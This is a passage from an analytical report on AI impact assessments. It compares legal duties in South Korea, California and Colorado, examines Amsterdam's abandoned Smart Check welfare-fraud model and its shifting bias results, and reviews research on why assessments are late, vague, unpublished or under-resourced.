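South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as Eichen notes. Under Article 35, as summarized by the law firm Shin & Kim, businesses that build high-impact AI into their products or services "must endeavor" to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand. A business that tried halfheartedly could probably claim to have complied. The article also gives assessed products priority in government purchasing, which may have more effect. That priority would give the software company a commercial reason to assess its model, although the company might know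 nothing about the office's payment hold.

The responsible minister can inspect businesses and order them to correct or suspend what they are doing, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. In the law's first year, however, the government has focused more on guidance than on penalties, 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*.

It is also unclear whom the Korean law covers. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that screens loan applications with AI it built itself. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the Act, not even to tell applicants about the software. Kang asked for clearer rules to prevent this reading, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for systems that could harm consumers but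 may fall outside the legal definition.

California's duty is firmer. Its rules on risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* page, though StateScoop reports that businesses have extra time to comply with some requirements, including the assessments. Businesses must regularly tell the regulator which assessments they have done and hand over the full reports on demand, according to FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025). This makes it harder to invent an assessment after a complaint. They must also review each assessment at least every three years, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Three years is a long time for an AI system, so an interval like this is useful only as a backstop to reviews triggered by changes.

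The California rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households. The rules would not cover a city benefits office.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete impact assessments, but the state replaced it before it came into operation. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and its main duties start on 1 January 2027. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's summary, lists no impact assessment among those duties. Developers must document a system's uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use the system, describe its role within 30 days of a decision against someone, and let that person correct wrong data and request a human review.

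Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must be able to overrule the decision, must consider the primary evidence and know the main factors behind the output, and must not simply default to that output. The benefits office's caseworkers would not meet these requirements because they would see only a score. People can demand a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only after an adverse outcome, which might not include receiving the full benefit four weeks late. The law also excludes some activities related to fraud prevention, so calling the score a "risk of fraud" might help the office avoid the law altogether, although the same label would bring it closer to an EU prohibition.

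Enforcement will probably be gentle at first. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to correct any fixable violation. The attorney general's office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits, and covers public benefits, which California's rules do not.

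| | Who must assess | How strict the duty is | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Required, except for pilots and waivers | The agency must stop a use that doesn't comply |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses with high-impact AI in their products or services | They "must endeavor" to do it | Priority in government purchasing |
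| California's privacy rules | Larger businesses, for certain uses of personal data | Required, with a review at least every three years | Regulators can demand the report |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Nobody | None | People can ask for an explanation and a review afterwards |

Colorado's approach helps people who know they have lost something and are willing to complain. It does little about unreported harms, which an assessment might have found. Even the strict duties in the table require only that somebody do an assessment and, in the US case, sign it. None of them specifies which findings should stop a system, so Amsterdam had to work that out for itself.

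### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. A Dutch national algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam and the French welfare agency CNAF had used risk models without ever testing them for bias. Amsterdam wanted to do better, and it disclosed its model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reprints their account.

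Caseworkers already read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records and visit homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that Smart Check would select fewer people for investigation and find more errors, saving 2.4 million euros a year and sparing up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city put extensive safeguards in place. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can explain, and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, leaving out nationality, gender, age and postcode. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city completed a data protection impact assessment, the Dutch fundamental rights assessment (IAMA) and several other reviews. It trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model. One employee would check each flagged application,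 a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and after its feedback they removed age and reduced the number of variables. The council was still opposed after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city could answer that caseworkers were already screening everybody, so the same objection applied to the old method. It had no such easy answer to the objection that it shouldn't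 profile applicants at all, but it went ahead with the experiment.

### The bias that changed direction

The city first tested the model on about eleven months of recent applications, which investigators re-examined without consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, it compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the original model's results to show how much the fairness judgment depends on the choice of measure.

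| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last because flags on them were more often mistaken. When two groups differ in how many applications need investigation, no realistic model can equalise all of these measures. The city made a good choice, since the second row shows how the burden of needless investigations falls on each group. But it was a choice about values, and the engineers would have had a different problem to fix if the city had chosen another measure.

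The city then *reweighted* the training data. Among past applications that deserved investigation, it made those from people with a non-Western nationality count less and those from people with a Western nationality count more. It did the opposite for applications that did not deserve investigation. On the past applications, this removed nearly all of the gap by nationality, but it also widened a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

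Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women. However, the city was encouraged by internal tests in which the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In a pilot lasting a few months in 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags now had consequences. The model was biased again during the pilot, but in the opposite direction.

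| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, on old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, on old applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

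Some of the difference between men and women could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the test from the hiring example would give a *z* of 1.4, which is too low to rule out chance. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, *z* would be 2.1 and the difference would be significant. A city that sets a limit on bias should also work out beforehand how many applications it needs to test whether the model meets that limit.

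The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain too. The joint article describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If so, the city gave up its best comparison just when the results began to matter. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to rely on the city to run their tests. The city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

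### The decision to stop, and two ways to read it

The project team wanted about twelve more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the elected city council in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte. If the forecast savings had been real, they would have covered this in under three months, so the spending was not reckless.

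On one reading, the process worked. The city had asked beforehand whether the model was unbiased and whether it was better than caseworkers. The answer to both was no, and a named official ended the project before the model could affect many more people. He overruled his own team, as the person who signs must be able to do. The tests also revealed a bias in the caseworkers' choices that nobody had measured before.

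The other reading is that the process failed because the people it was meant to protect had objected at the start and the city overruled them. De Zwart said the city had used every tool of responsible AI and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". City council member Elisabeth IJmker learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and the council was informed but not asked to vote. She thought the protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the same disagreement over whether better procedures can make such systems acceptable.

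The first reading is right about the testing, but the second is more convincing about the decision, because the city stopped for a different reason from the Participation Council's. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept using the model, and the objection to profiling would have been just as strong, since no bias test could have resolved it.

Critics of the project have a weaker case on what the city did after dropping the model. It went back to a method that, by its own analysis, was biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old system discriminates. Dropping a model means using something else in its place, so the city should have held the caseworkers to the same criteria as the model. M-25-21 rightly calls on agencies to consider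 the effects of both using and not using AI.

The public record is out of date as well. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as "out of use", but the entry still states that the model is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and treats most groups more equally. It omits the pilot's results, although it was last edited in September 2025. An official in another city could read it and conclude that the idea had worked.

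Amsterdam could have dealt with the objection to profiling much earlier. The Participation Council sent its letter in March 2022, two months before the first bias test and about a year before the elected council heard of the project. The city could have asked the elected council to vote on the letter that spring, before the model had scored any live applications.

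## What hinders assessments in practice

Amsterdam had four years, about half a million euros and plenty of expert advice to assess its model. Most organisations have less. Researchers have interviewed people who carry out assessments, compared a published assessment with applicants' experiences, and audited systems already in use. A better questionnaire would remove only some of the obstacles they found.

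### Knowing how to assess a right

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that none of the AI providers or deployers it interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way (*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. One deployer in asylum counted respect for the right to asylum among its "unspoken premises". The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025 and covered AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, with a focus on systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Of the 38 people interviewed, 26 worked for organisations that develop or use such systems, and 12 were outside experts.

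None of the respondents in public benefits mentioned the right to social security and social assistance. The omission may be partly a matter of wording, since a manager who worries about tenants missing their rent is thinking about that right without naming it. But a team that starts from data protection will probably spend its time on the risk of leaked bank statements and may never discuss the payment hold.

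The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply at the time of the interviews, so the interviews show a starting point rather than a failure to comply. The sample is also too small to represent five countries. FRA had trouble finding organisations willing to talk, and those that agreed may have been more confident than the rest.

Interviewees asked for templates, training and help with measuring bias. One deployer in employment chose a measure that was easy to explain, because with ten other measures "you can tell 10 different stories". Some organisations in public benefits had no data on sensitive characteristics, or didn't know how to handle such data, so they found it hard to test for discrimination. The benefits office would have this problem with ethnicity, because its records don't include it.

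FRA recommends guidance for each field, with practical examples of how a system could affect particular rights. An expert who helps organisations assess AI described a model that contains questions about 50 rights and first excludes those irrelevant to the system. This saves time, but a benefits team might well exclude the right to physical safety unless somebody had thought of applicants who have fled a violent partner.

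### Late starts and routine answers

Privacy professionals have had templates for years, so their experience suggests how much a template can do. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) draws on interviews with 26 of them in 17 countries, mostly in Europe, between February and April 2025. The interviewees had 4 to 29 years of experience, but only five said they had carried out a FRIA, so the study is mainly about privacy and data protection assessments. It is still a useful warning, because EU law has required DPIAs since 2018 and organisations have had time to make them routine.

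Five participants said that organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought. When it starts late, the system is harder to change, and the assessment mainly records decisions that managers have already made. For example, the benefits office could make the removal of postcodes from the model a condition of signing the contract, but if it starts its assessment after signing, the software company could charge extra to remove them.

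Some projects avoid a full assessment. Many organisations first ask a few screening questions, and one participant warned that somebody who doesn't understand the process may answer them wrongly. Another criticised broad questions, such as whether a project uses personal data, because it is too easy to say no. Asking separately about names, biometric data and other categories makes it harder to say no.

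Even a full assessment may get little scrutiny. Twelve of the 26 participants had no explicit criteria for deciding whether an assessment was good enough. One said it is very hard to know whether the answers are accurate without testing them. Twenty-one discussed involving the people whose data an organisation uses, and 11 of them said this rarely or never happened, for reasons that included cost and clients who saw no point in it. One participant said the finished document is set aside and eventually forgotten.

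Organisational and cultural obstacles came up in 23 of the 26 interviews. These included a lack of resources, resistance to starting an assessment, and a focus on risks to the organisation instead of risks to people. Only seven participants complained about a lack of methods and guidance. These counts show what participants chose to discuss, not how common each problem is, but they suggest that the templates FRA's interviewees asked for will not be enough. Wairimu and colleagues similarly conclude that an assessment's quality depends less on the template or tool than on whether the assessment is part of how the organisation makes decisions.

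They recommend starting early, giving people clear responsibilities and involving those with relevant knowledge. The benefits office could support this with a rule that its finance department may not pay the software company's first invoice until somebody has signed the assessment. It could also name an owner for each safeguard and set a date for someone else to check that the safeguard works.

### What the provider knows and the deployer does not

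Even a skilled team that starts early may lack the information it needs. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The vendor did not disclose its matching method, or the results of any fairness tests it had run, to the agency or the auditors.

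The records still showed that the agency shortlisted women at lower rates than men for some jobs. For jobs paying between 15,000 and 24,000 euros, it shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs, the rates were 9.00% and 11.87%, a ratio of 0.76. Both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold. These gaps are not apparent in the overall figures, where women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired.

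However, the audit could not establish whether these gaps came from the platform, the agency's staff or differences between candidates. The data contained nothing about qualifications or experience. The agency was partly responsible for the missing information, because it kept no record of the search terms its staff used or why they rejected people, and full access to TalentClue would not have supplied those details.

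Participants in the privacy study described similar trouble with vendors. Some very large vendors supplied a ready-made assessment that saved their customers a lot of work, but other vendors' documents were inadequate, and one participant called them intentionally vague. Another participant said that the deployer has to carry out the FRIA but may be unable to make a more powerful provider fix the problems it finds.

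The benefits office has several ways to get information about its model:

| Source | What it can supply | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's documents under Article 13 of the AI Act | Accuracy, performance for particular groups, and foreseeable misuse that may threaten rights | The duty is among those postponed to December 2027, and the provider does not know how the office treats applicants |
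| Contract | Results on the city's own past applications, reasons for scores, and a right to send in an auditor | A small buyer may have little bargaining power |
| The office's own tests | How scores change when one detail of an application changes | The tests show that the model reacts to a detail, not why |
| Article 77 of the AI Act | Documents, and in some situations technical tests | Only public bodies that protect fundamental rights can use it |

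The office could start with its own tests, which require only the ability to submit applications. Suppose it takes 500 old applications from a wealthy district, changes each postcode to one in a poor district, and submits both versions. If 40 applications move onto the list and two move off, the office knows that postcodes affect which applications are listed, even if the company never explains how.

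Buyers can also negotiate together. A Dutch privacy adviser in the study by Wairimu and colleagues carries out "umbrella" assessments of cloud providers, which cover risks common to many customers. The adviser also described using an institution's bargaining power to obtain audit rights, so that independent auditors could check whether a provider deleted data as promised. Ten cities that want the same benefits software could share an assessment and negotiate audit rights together, ideally before any of them signs a contract.

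### What applicants can see

An organisation that has the facts may still publish an assessment that means little to the people it concerns. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment that Canada's immigration department published for a system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas. The system approves the eligibility of some routine applicants, but an officer still screens them before a visa is issued, and only officers can refuse an application.

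The researchers compared this assessment and its expert review with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to sort the posts into 42 topics, then closely read the three specifically about these visas, which made up about 5% of all posts. They found three mismatches.

| | The department's account | The applicants' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How decisions are made | The model is not difficult to interpret or explain | People compare bank balances and refusal letters to guess what is enough |
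| Differences between countries | The assessment refers to bias testing by gender but says little about nationality | People ask whether their passport or an existing US visa affects their chances |
| Waiting | The overall impact is moderate, with "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms | People describe an urgent job offer, and a pregnancy for which a woman needs her parents' help |

Part of the first mismatch comes from the form, where only nine of the 65 questions about risk ask for a long written explanation. The department also mentions bias tests and other safeguards but keeps many of the documents about them private, so outsiders can't check its claims.

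The forums are weaker evidence about what the sorting system does. People whose visas arrived quickly have little reason to post, and people who were refused can't tell whether the system affected their case. One post describes a man whose trip included a layover of about four hours in Canada. He reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars, and his refusal letter said that his finances were insufficient. An officer must have made that decision, so even a perfect description of the model wouldn't have told the man how much money he needed. The study is much better evidence that the published assessment fails to answer applicants' questions than that the system is to blame for their problems.

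Such guesswork can also do harm. Das and colleagues point out that applicants with typical cases can learn from one another, while those with unusual circumstances get less help. Some may also adapt their applications to what they think officers want, which could lead to more checks and longer waits for later applicants.

The researchers want assessments to consider applicants' experiences and give people information they can use. For the benefits office, this could mean a one-page notice stating how long a check usually takes, how many checks find nothing, which documents settle a check fastest, and whom to call if the rent is due. The office should also publish waiting times for each district to show differences between groups, since an average of four weeks could hide a wait of two weeks in one district and six in another.

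### Cost, and systems that nobody assesses

Nine of the 26 privacy professionals said organisations see DPIAs as a burden, and five said the work takes a lot of time. One warned of "assessment fatigue" as the AI Act adds another assessment to those already required.

The cost matters more to small organisations because much of the work is the same however many people a system affects. Suppose the benefits office spends 7,500 euros on 150 hours of staff time, 1,200 euros on fees for workshop participants and 6,300 euros on an outside reviewer. The total of 15,000 euros comes to 75 cents for each of its 20,000 yearly applications. A town with 600 applications a year would pay 25 euros per application for the same assessment.

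Ten such towns could share the parts that concern only the software, but each would still have to assess its own procedures. If the shared work cost 12,000 euros and the local work cost another 3,000 per town, each town would pay 4,200 euros, or 7 euros per application.

In much of the world, few organisations seem to assess AI systems at all. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published external audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They also cite an inventory of 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America and the Caribbean. Information about whether these systems are still in use, how they work or whether anyone has evaluated them is mostly unavailable.

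Twenty out of 234 is not a coverage rate, because the inventory covers one region, whereas the search covered several and included some commercial products. The search also left out assessments that governments did in-house or never published. But even if it missed half of the published work, the total would be tiny for regions that contain most of the world's people.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that a lack of funding hinders assessments more than a lack of skill, because people acquire the skill once somebody pays for the work. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants and to include its cost in each project's budget. Both work for Eticas, which carries out such audits and would benefit from this rule. They argue that their own evaluations were small and cheap, but acknowledge that the low cost is partly due to having done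 several hundred of them. A new team in a country without experienced auditors would need more time and money, so funders would probably have to pay for training as well.

A requirement from funders could still work faster than legislation, because a small number of institutions finance many of these systems. It would not cover systems that governments buy with their own money.

### Reasons to find nothing

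Many assessors judge projects that their own organisation wants to go ahead. Providers decide for themselves whether the AI Act's exemption for preparatory systems covers their product, as long as they register that decision. In FRA's interviews, people sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. When the classification is that uncertain, a company will be tempted to choose the one that requires the least work.

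The market does little to correct this. One provider told FRA that customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights for it to develop internal guidelines. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found the same lack of reward in thirteen assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The development teams shared their data and code willingly, but a team that followed every recommendation got no certificate, no advantage in procurement and no better access to funding.

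An organisation that publishes an honest assessment can suffer for it. If the benefits office publishes its estimate that one to ten households a year may lose their homes, while a neighbouring city with the same model and the same payment hold writes "little to no impact", journalists will call the first office. Its managers may conclude that they should write less next time, or investigate less so that they have nothing to report. Of the 21 privacy professionals who discussed publication, ten said that organisations do not publish their assessments, and only five said that theirs were public.

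Secrecy can hide what a model actually predicts, as an audit of a child-welfare model in a Latin American country shows. The model scored 3.9 million children to help local offices decide which ones needed attention. Its developers said it measured risk to a child's rights, but it predicted whether the authorities would separate the child from their family. They had tested five possible targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best.

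The main measure of the model's performance was 0.94, on a scale where 1 means that it always ranks a child who will be separated from their family above one who won't. This is easy to misread as 94% accuracy. Only about three in 1,000 children were separated, and the model detected 73% of them. The system suggested alerts for the top 5% of scores. Among 100,000 typical children, it would flag 5,000, including about 219 of the 300 who would be separated. A caseworker who misread the score as 94% accuracy might not look again at the 81 or so it missed.

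Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The auditors therefore don't know whether anyone followed their recommendations, and assume that the model is still in use. By contrast, a development bank published Eticas's audit of a Brazilian hospital system. Eticas found that only 39.3% of the system's alerts for women aged 18 to 39 were correct, compared with 67.9% for men of the same age. Hospitals elsewhere can use this finding when they consider similar software.

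Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose using contracts to commit to publication before anyone knows the results. They point to medicine, where in 2005 journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may explain part of this fall, but it is large enough to suggest that many researchers had been choosing which results to emphasise.

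Compulsory publication alone would not make assessments candid. Canadian departments must publish theirs, and some still give the vaguest answers the form allows. A government could require specific figures in every public version, such as the number of needless checks and the error rate for each group, so that a system no longer appears safe because its assessment omits them. Security details could go to the regulator in a separate annex. The regulator should also treat a harm that an organisation disclosed and tried to prevent more leniently than one it never investigated.

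### Self-assessment or outside audit

The people who run a system know things that would take an outsider weeks to learn. A benefits office, for example, knows when tenants pay their rent and which letters confuse applicants, and it can assess a system before buying it. But the office may want the project to succeed, and its staff may not know how to test a model.

Outside auditors bring skill and some independence, but they often arrive late. The Barcelona audit was published almost four years after the end of the period its data covered. Its funding terms also limited it to bias and fairness, so it did not measure effects on privacy or examine how the agency governed the system. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but was denied access to it, so it could publish only its method and its human rights findings.

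Independence doesn't guarantee a thorough audit either. Galdón-Clavell cites a review of 391 employers covered by New York City's rule on hiring audits. Only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported passing results. The tools may have been that good, but employers with poor results may have chosen not to post their audits.

FRA recommends combining self-assessment with oversight by independent bodies that have enough money and expertise. Its interviewers did not ask about oversight, so this is more a judgement based on the weaknesses they found than a tested remedy. The judgement is convincing because an outside body can correct for bias and lack of skill, while only the office can redesign its own procedures in time. However, data protection authorities may struggle to provide this oversight. Seven of the 26 privacy professionals described the authorities' enforcement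 as weak, and several said that the authorities did not follow up on assessments.

Authorities with few staff could audit a random sample of assessments. Suppose 200 public bodies each file an assessment, and 60 of them contain a serious error. If the authority audits ten at random, the chance that it misses all 60 is under 3%. Ten audits would correct only a few of the errors, but they would show that the problem is widespread, and every organisation would know that it could be audited too. The authority should choose and pay the auditors, since an auditor who depends on the audited organisation for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

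### Whether assessments reduce harm

None of these studies measured whether assessments reduce harm to people. Organisations have used privacy assessments for decades, but Wairimu and colleagues describe robust evidence of their benefits as scarce. Organisations also rely heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, but FRA (2025) describes current approaches to reducing risk as fragmented and their effectiveness as "unproven".

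The weaker evidence is mildly encouraging. In the privacy study, 24 of the 26 participants named benefits of DPIAs for organisations, such as legal compliance and a better view of what their staff do with data. Fifteen named benefits for the people whose data the organisations use. Two said they would stop an activity if the risks were too high. These are opinions from people whose profession depends on assessments, and the study does not include a count of stopped projects.

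Assessments also find problems that organisations can fix. In the thirteen assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, Eticas identified significant risks in every system. For a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, it recommended balancing the number of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before publication. Both changes sound sensible and cheap, but the paper does not report whether they were made or whether farmers benefited. The lessons from fifteen Dutch assessments have a similar limit, since completing an assessment does not show that it prevented harm.

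Some systems have stopped after an outside examination or a test. In Buenos Aires, campaigners challenged a facial recognition system that was supposed to search only for fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the courts declared the system unconstitutional. This case is better evidence of an effect than any questionnaire offers, but it required a lawsuit. Despite its earlier paperwork, Amsterdam still needed to test its pilot on live applications, and it ended the pilot after those tests.

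Comparing results before and after an assessment can easily mislead. In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women on shortlists shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The audit found no record of a deliberate intervention, and shortlisting rates fell for both sexes over the same period. If the agency had completed an impact assessment in 2019, it might have credited the assessment with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

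A fair test of impact assessments needs a comparison group. Suppose a national ministry offers the same software to 60 benefits offices. It could randomly choose 30 to complete a full assessment with outside review before launch, while the others follow their usual procedures. After a year, researchers would telephone a random sample of households from each office and compare the number of needless checks, the length of the delays, and the late fees and evictions that followed. They should also record which safeguards each office introduced, because an assessment is unlikely to affect applicants unless it changes what the office does. If the ministry already had good reason to think that withholding payment does serious harm, the comparison offices would have to pay applicants during checks throughout the trial.
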